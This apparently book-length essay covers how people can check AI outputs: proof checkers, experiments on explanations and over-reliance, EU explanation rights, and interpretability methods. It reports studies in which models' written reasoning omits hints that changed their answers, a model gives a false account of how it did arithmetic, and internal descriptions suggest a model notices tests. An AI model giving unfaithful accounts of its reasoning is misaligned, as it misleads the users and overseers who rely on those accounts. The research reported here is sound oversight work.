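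A checker can be wrong too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI became good at finding them. The communities therefore ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner had also just created a checker with a mathematical proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Durán and Formanek could not say where a chain of reliable processes ends, but in this case most of it ends at set theory, which mathematicians already rely on for nearly everything else.

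A proof checker cannot tell whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it. A true statement that wasn't the intended one would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass. The post also found that the Lean code OpenAI had released for 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result in about 38 cases, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

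*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved, and experts examined that statement. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Lean's library. Mathematicians therefore had to understand what the proof established, but not how. They could be certain that the hypothesis was true before anyone had explained the new ideas in the proof.

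They did not have to trust the AI either. The kernel would have rejected the bad proofs even if the AI had written 99 of them for every good one. This works because mathematicians agree exactly on what counts as a proof, and a machine can test each step without information about the outside world. But whether two medicines are safe together depends on what happens in people's bodies, so logical rules alone cannot settle it. For most tasks people give AI, the available checks are partial or come too late.

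| Output | How someone could check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Run several proof checkers | The theorem is not the one people wanted |
| A computer program | Run it on test cases | Failures on other inputs |
| A claim with a source | Read the source | Errors in the source |
| Advice about two medicines | Ask a pharmacist or look up trials | Risks for patients unlike those in the trials |
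| A prediction of arrest within two years | Wait two years | The judge has already had to decide |

Without a reliable checker, users have to judge answers themselves, so a remedy should help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Simply increasing their trust in a system is easier. Kayser-Bril complains that some specialists now study users' psychology to make black boxes inspire trust, which is different from making the systems trustworthy.

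A friendlier design might lead people to accept more of a system's right answers but also more of its wrong ones. A developer who counted only how often people accepted answers would see this as an improvement. A better approach would lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even if they accepted fewer answers overall.

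## Explanations of single answers and their effect on reliance

Developers often add an explanation to an answer to help people judge it. A bank's software might list the facts that raised an applicant's risk score, and a chatbot might give reasons, links or an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Readers can use an explanation to learn why the system produced the answer, but only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. They can also use it to check whether the answer is right, and a sound argument helps with that even if the system reached the answer some other way.

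Experiments on explanations test whether knowing more about an answer brings people's reliance closer to what the system's accuracy warrants. This bears on the last step in the argument that size leads to overtrust. Many used small programs that predict prices or loan defaults, so their results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

### Scores for the inputs that mattered

LIME, a 2016 method for explaining single predictions, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most importance to the copies most like the original. The formula gives each part of the input a weight, and these weights are the explanation. For a tweet that a filter marked as offensive, LIME might delete different words each time and find that the filter stops marking the tweet whenever one particular word is missing.

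The formula describes the model only near this input. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, and LIME explains its decision about someone who earns £60,000. If the income in every altered copy is between £55,000 and £65,000, income makes no difference and gets a weight of zero. That weight is correct for small changes in income, but the applicant may conclude that the model ignores income altogether.

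SHAP, a widely used alternative, relies on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP takes the difference between a typical prediction and the prediction for one case, and divides it among the model's inputs. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP to explain a loan model. Every applicant started from a 32 percent risk of default, and for one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 points.

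A simpler model might use only two facts about an applicant. It predicts a risk of 32 percent with neither fact, 52 percent with only a past default, 42 percent with only a low income, and 72 percent with both. If the method adds the default first, each fact contributes 20 points. If it adds the low income first, the income contributes 10 points and the default 30. Each fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 25 points for the default and 15 for the income. The two values add up to the whole 40-point difference between the predictions with neither fact and with both.

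Shapley values always add up, but they hide how the facts work together. A low income alone raises the risk by 10 points, but its score is 15, and a reader can't tell from the score that the other 5 points depend on the past default. For large inputs, a program can only estimate the scores from a sample of the possible orders, because seven facts have 5,040 orders but the number for a 1,000-word prompt has more than 2,500 digits. The program also has to run the model with some facts missing. It usually fills the gaps with values from other cases, which can create unrealistic people, such as a retired 19-year-old.

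For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affected the prediction. One method, integrated gradients, gradually turns a blank picture into the real one and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel along the way. The map shows where the important pixels are but not which feature there affected the prediction. For example, a bright patch around someone's eyes could be due to their wrinkles or their glasses.

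### Reasons written by the model

A chatbot can also explain an answer in words. It generates the explanation one token at a time, like all its output, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. To get explanations for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT wrote a supporting paragraph for every answer, right or wrong.

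Users often take such text as an account of how the model works. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected this. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to give "answers that look like an explanation".

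Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning, unlike reasons written afterwards, can influence the answer. It may still leave out something else that influenced the answer. In their survey *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether models' answers are faithful to the reasoning they show.

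To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this, for example, by arranging sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

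Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that models could use only by working through several steps, and the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about hard problems than about easy ones. These tests detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant, and the exact percentages may no longer hold because all of the models are old by the standards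 of late 2026.

### Links and confidence scores

A link lets the reader check an answer against a source outside the model. Some chatbots search the web first and write the answer from what they find. Other systems write the answer first and then look for pages that match it, so the link may support the answer but played no part in producing it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search tools often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) adds that even a correctly cited passage can be wrong, or misleading without its context.

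A statement of confidence may come from the model's own probabilities, its choice of words or a separate program. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's wording often conveys little of the information in its probabilities. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a separate program alongside a network that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The program gave each photograph a reliability score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the network's processing of it resembled its processing of the training pictures. One photograph had a cancer score of 98 but a reliability score of only 11. The reliability score measures familiarity, and a network can also be wrong about a mole that looks like those it was trained on.

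### Whether people notice a bad explanation

Users can't see the process that an explanation is supposed to match, so they may be unable to tell a faithful explanation from a meaningless one. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this with filters for offensive tweets. The filters were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and the researchers had trained the worst one with the labels reversed. Of the 286 participants in the analysis, some saw highlights on the four words that had most affected the filter's decision, some saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw none.

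The researchers checked the highlights by giving the most accurate filter only the four highlighted words. Its decision matched the one it made on the full tweet 98 percent of the time with the faithful highlights and 74 percent of the time with the random ones.

The filter's accuracy affected people's trust more than the highlights did. Neither kind of highlight raised reported trust, and with the most accurate filter both lowered it slightly, from an average of 3.0 to 2.7. With the 76 percent filter, only the random highlights lowered trust, so people could at least partly tell that those highlights were meaningless.

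Participants' behaviour was less reassuring. They labelled the tweets themselves before seeing the filter's decisions, and could then change their labels. When the most accurate filter was wrong and they had been right, those who saw faithful highlights switched to the wrong label 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who saw no highlights. Faithful highlights may have made the filter's rare mistakes more convincing. But each person had very few chances to make this error, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous.

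Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that people were even less sensitive to the quality of explanations. In their experiment, 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs. Most participants saw a network's guess, and some also saw a saliency map. Some maps were faithful and mostly highlighted the face, some came from a faulty network that had learned to use the background, and some were random.

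| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and faithful map | 8.0 |
| Guess and map from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The network's guess helped, but the maps made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the guess. People rated the faithful maps 5.4 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed that the random maps highlighted the wrong places but followed the network anyway, because its age estimates seemed about right.

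Explanations may still make people feel that they understand a system. Chromik and colleagues gave 107 people online a table of loan applications and the model's predictions, at first without explanations. Participants rated their understanding of the model at 4.3 out of 7 on average, and at 4.8 after exploring the Shapley values. They then tried to predict the model's output for new applicants and got an average of 2.7 of 8 questions right, where guessing would have given 1.9. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.6.

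These participants spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations for a model with just seven inputs. In a supervised version with 40 people, participants spent nearly ten minutes but got only 2.9 questions right.

### Models with their workings on show

Rudin proposes instead using a model that people can read, which needs no separate explanation and so raises no question of whether the explanation is faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such models help ordinary people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants predicted the prices of apartments in New York.

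In the first experiment, participants had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example, while others saw only the predicted price. The two versions of the model gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

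People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Similarly, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found in a study of 1,000 people that participants got worse at working out a model's output as the number of operations rose. But people who saw the two-fact formula did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

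The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the formula showed why it happened. The same happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model's prediction, and those who were shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A readable model can therefore distract a person who just wants a price,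 even if it helps someone who knows where to look, such as an engineer searching for errors.

### Seeing results and reading warnings

People could also learn how much to rely on a system by finding out when it was right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a model that was about 79 percent accurate, and could revise their estimates.

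Some participants saw a bar chart of the facts that mattered most, either to the model overall (from SHAP) or to its prediction for that couple (from LIME). Some learned after each couple whether the two had in fact wanted another date, and others got both kinds of information or neither. The researchers called their main measure behavioural trust, but it is a measure of reliance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

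If a person first estimates 40 percent and the model predicts 80, changing the estimate to 60 gives a weight of 0.5. Changing it to 90 gives a weight of 1.25, because the person has gone further than the model advised.

Learning the outcomes raised the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.15 or less, and most of those estimates could have been due to chance. Neither had much effect on accuracy. Learning the outcomes improved it slightly in the first experiment, but there was no clear improvement in the second.

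Seeing outcomes seems to have made people react more extremely to the model's advice. The share of estimates that overshot the advice rose from 8 to 21 percent, and the share that moved in the opposite direction rose from 3 to 7 percent. When following the model had made someone's estimate worse, they tended to rely on it less for later couples. A single date is weak evidence about a model that is right four times in five, so people may need many outcomes, or a summary of them, to learn how much to rely on it.

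A developer could instead describe the system's weaknesses in advance. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 people from a representative British sample, who rated their trust in 15 predictions about skin photographs without learning whether any were right. Beforehand, one group saw that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group saw no examples.

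The warning had modest effects. Compared with seeing no examples, it changed how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the network's accuracy in about half of the analyses. It did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole once the analysis accounted for their general tendency to trust AI. The examples made little difference, and people did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

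Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The predictions explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and accuracy, and the introduction about 3 percent. But part of this difference comes from how the gap is calculated. Even if everyone always gave a trust rating of 70, the gap would vary between groups that saw more and less accurate predictions. For the trust ratings themselves, the predictions explained about 6 percent of the variation and the introduction about 5 percent.

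### Reasons and links from a chatbot

For language models, the experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between reasons and links. It used the same fictional model, Theta, as the later study by Chen and colleagues. The 308 American participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions after reading Theta's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of reasons, three clickable links to real and relevant pages, both, or neither.

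The first two columns of numbers in this table show how often people accepted Theta's answers. The last two, calculated from these rates, show how many of people's final answers would be right if Theta were 50 or 90 percent accurate.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, Theta 50% right | Final accuracy, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
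| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Reasons | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Giving reasons for an answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, while giving links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help.

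The best design depends on the model's accuracy. Links alone work best when the model is right half the time, but links with reasons would do better above about 57 percent accuracy. This assumes that people would accept the same share of answers from a more accurate model, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

People in this experiment accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. For example, one answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, all of them for wrong answers, so the difference could partly reflect those three questions.

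Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer more often than those who did not (37 percent of the time versus 24 percent), but they were still wrong most of the time. The links may not account for the whole difference, because careful people may click more.

If people rarely open links, an irrelevant link may reassure them as much as a relevant one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a search engine had matched to the finished answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions.

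People rated answers as more trustworthy when they included citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent, and they tended to trust those answers less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or started to doubt it after seeing an irrelevant page. The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because it did not record whether anyone acted on an answer.

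### Making a check worth the effort

Ignoring links can be sensible. If one answer in five is wrong and correcting a mistake is worth 50p to someone, checking an answer is worth at most 10p of their effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this is why so many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. In one earlier study, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

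They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could catch the mistake by following the route.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but not in small or medium ones. Also as predicted, over-reliance fell more with an easier-to-follow explanation than with a written list of turns such as "left, up, right", and it fell when participants could earn more money for a correct answer.

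These results show that people don't accept wrong answers just because they come with an explanation. But few real explanations expose mistakes as clearly as a line through a wall. If a chatbot says two medicines are safe together and gives bad reasons, a reader without medical knowledge has no quick way to find the faulty step.

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. A system might require them to commit to their own answer first, or make them wait for the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that measures like these reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Participants also tended to put less trust in the systems they performed better with, and to like those systems less.

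According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures also made people accept fewer of the AI's right answers. Thinking first does not always help. In one version of the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues, people who guessed before seeing the network's guess had an average error of 8.5 years, about the same as those who saw its guess immediately. Perhaps people learn less from looking again at a face than at an apartment's details, where they may notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

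### Legal rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers certain decisions that companies make about people entirely by automated means, such as refusing them a loan or a contract. It entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

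A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

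The explanation therefore has to be both understandable and true to what the system did. That is fairly easy with a short list of rules. With a large network, the full calculation is accurate but useless to the customer. A short list of Shapley values is easy to read, but it leaves out how the facts interacted. Telling someone that they would have passed with €200 more income a month avoids part of the problem, since the company can test this by rerunning the model.

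Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 regulation postponed the main rules for these high-risk uses to December 2027. Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.

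Neither right helps someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, because the chatbot's developer has not made a decision about that person.

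## Translating a network's internals into human terms

Because a chatbot's stated reasons may not match the process behind its answers, interpretability researchers study the network itself. If they could describe a whole network in readable terms, people might be able to understand it despite its size. Their results are therefore relevant to whether size makes a network incomprehensible, which is the first step from size to overtrust.

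Any description a person can hold in mind has to be far shorter than the network. If someone summed up Kimi K3 in a 1,000-character paragraph, each character would have to stand for 2.8 billion parameters. Such a summary has to leave things out, much as an underground railway map leaves out the true distances between stations, which makes it excellent for changing trains but a poor guide to whether walking would be quicker.

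### Splitting a layer's state into features

Because of superposition, a single neuron may have no simple label. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features again. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's state, which is a list of numbers, at each token.
2. The first half of the autoencoder turns each state into a much longer list, with one number for the strength of each feature. It sets negative totals to zero.
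3. The second half has an arrow for each feature. It multiplies each arrow by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the state.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's own parameters to reduce this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the original state, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and f₁ to fₙ are the strengths of the features. The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the two states. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets how much it counts. (This version assumes that every arrow has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long arrows.)

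In the two-neuron layer that stores cats, cars and boats as three arrows, a photo of a cat and a car produces the state (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the arrows can rebuild this state exactly with strengths of 1 for cat and 1 for car. It can also use 2 for cat, 2 for car and 1 for boat, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first.

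The penalty also makes the description slightly wrong. If the autoencoder lowers the strengths of cat and car to 0.9, the error rises from 0 to 0.01, but the penalty falls to 0.18. The total is then 0.19 instead of 0.2.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. The rebuilt states missed up to 35 percent of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving only about 12 million usable.

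### Putting a name to a feature

Training does not name the features or ensure that people can name them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that features nobody could read would achieve just as low a loss. To name a feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

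The best-known example from 2024 is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the passages that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, while passages about similar bridges and other tourist sights activated it more weakly. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted the label, and the strongest ones fitted it well. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge and to text about it in several other languages, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text.

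They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, which they could not have established from the matching passages alone.

A first guess at a label is often too broad or too narrow. One feature was active when a programmer had typed "rihgt" for "right", so it might have been a feature for misspellings. The researchers tried other text to find out:

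| Text | Was the feature active? |
|---|---|
| A misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme code | Yes |
| The same misspelling in an English sentence | No |
| Python code that divides by zero | Yes |
| Python code that tries to repeat a word −1 times | Yes |

Researchers concluded that one of a model's features represents errors in code. When they turned it up, the model produced an error message for code that had no mistake. When they turned it down on code with a real mistake, the model gave the result that correct code would have produced.

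Templeton and colleagues had no good way to check whether a feature is active every time its concept appears. They found that randomly sampled features were easier to interpret than randomly sampled neurons, though later work by Tigges and colleagues suggests that better descriptions make many neurons interpretable too.

### Tracing a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method for working out how active features lead to one another and to an answer, which a list of those features does not explain. They build a substitute for the model's neurons out of more readable features. The substitute does not match the original exactly, so they add the differences back as "error nodes", which make its output match the model's but which nobody can interpret. For a given prompt, they trace how strongly each feature raised or lowered others, remove the ones that had little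 effect, and group the rest by hand into a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

*Circuit Tracing* describes the method and tries it on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a substitute with 30 million features.

In one case, researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped select the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

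This diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the method missed the plan.

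The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Someone who saw only that explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

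Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they think it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases are successes, so they show that a model can plan a rhyme but not how often its workings are this easy to follow.

### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could also train a less tangled network from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

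They then looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could do a simple task. One task was to close a quotation in Python, where the closing mark can be single or double but must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

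Another circuit detects whether one list is inside another, so that the model can close the right number of brackets. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, so understanding the small circuit also helped predict how less readable models behave.

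A sparse model is easier to read, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 25,000 times that many. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero parameters in such models can be explained individually, compared with far fewer in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed that change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark.

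### Descriptions in plain English

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that works on much more capable models and produces sentences instead of lists or diagrams. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a layer's state into a short text, and the second learns to rebuild the state from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second rebuild the state accurately.

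This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them in ordinary English, the researchers start by training the first copy to imitate summaries written by another model, then penalise it for straying too far from that style. The rebuilt states scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the imitation stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average state and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to have developed a secret code.

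The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the descriptions again mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and had the second copy turn both versions into states. When they added the difference between these states to the model's own state, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

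The method also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the user's message suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

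The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one description produced for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any important finding by another method.

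Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. It has not published these models' parameter counts, so the size of the largest network the method has been used on is unclear. Researchers can also use it on open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

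In one test, Qwen had to work out the age of a blog's author, the period of an old book or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own internal states than when given the text itself, so the states held information that the model did not use when asked directly. Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions may help stronger models less in this test.

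Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims. In a short final stage of training, they used another model to reward statements it could verify and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague.

### When a description fits but is wrong

A description can identify something without being correct. At a party, "the man drinking wine" may pick out the right person even if his glass contains grape juice. Šekrst and Geld argue that the text from natural language autoencoders can be wrong in the same way, because the second copy only needs enough information to rebuild the state. A score of 0.8 measures how closely the rebuilt state matches the original, so it doesn't show how much of the text is true.

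For example, the descriptions sometimes mention that Claude is taking a test, even when Claude hasn't written that it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference, but argue that it could be a response to artificial wording or a familiar exam format rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

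Results from Bazzani and Mossing support their distinction between rebuilding a state and describing it. Scores on all the tests improved early in training. Later, some scores fell even as the second copy got better at rebuilding the states, including those on a test about the period of a book and another about the methods the model used to solve mathematical problems.

Labels for single features have a similar problem. According to Šekrst and Geld, a label may predict when a feature is active only because it names something that usually occurs alongside the real cause. People can also choose only from categories they already have, so they may call a feature "bridge" when the network groups things in a way that has no name. Beckmann and Queloz think the Golden Gate Bridge feature withstands this objection, because its strongest activations were specific to that bridge and changing it altered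 the model's answers in a fitting way. That defence covers one feature, and researchers have not tested most of the millions of others as closely.

An account of how a model works should help people predict what it will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by asking predictors whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Predictors with tools that read internal states, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than those with only the conversation. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictors used the tools, without success. The descriptions of internal states usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the change did alter the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of cases.

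Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements helped much. They suggest that a model's state may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. If so, researchers will have to change the prompt or the network and see what happens, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme.

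### The case against full understanding

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should not expect to explain large models neuron by neuron. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain a decision by listing what each neuron did. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, and the model would probably not have needed to be so large if a paragraph could capture what they do.

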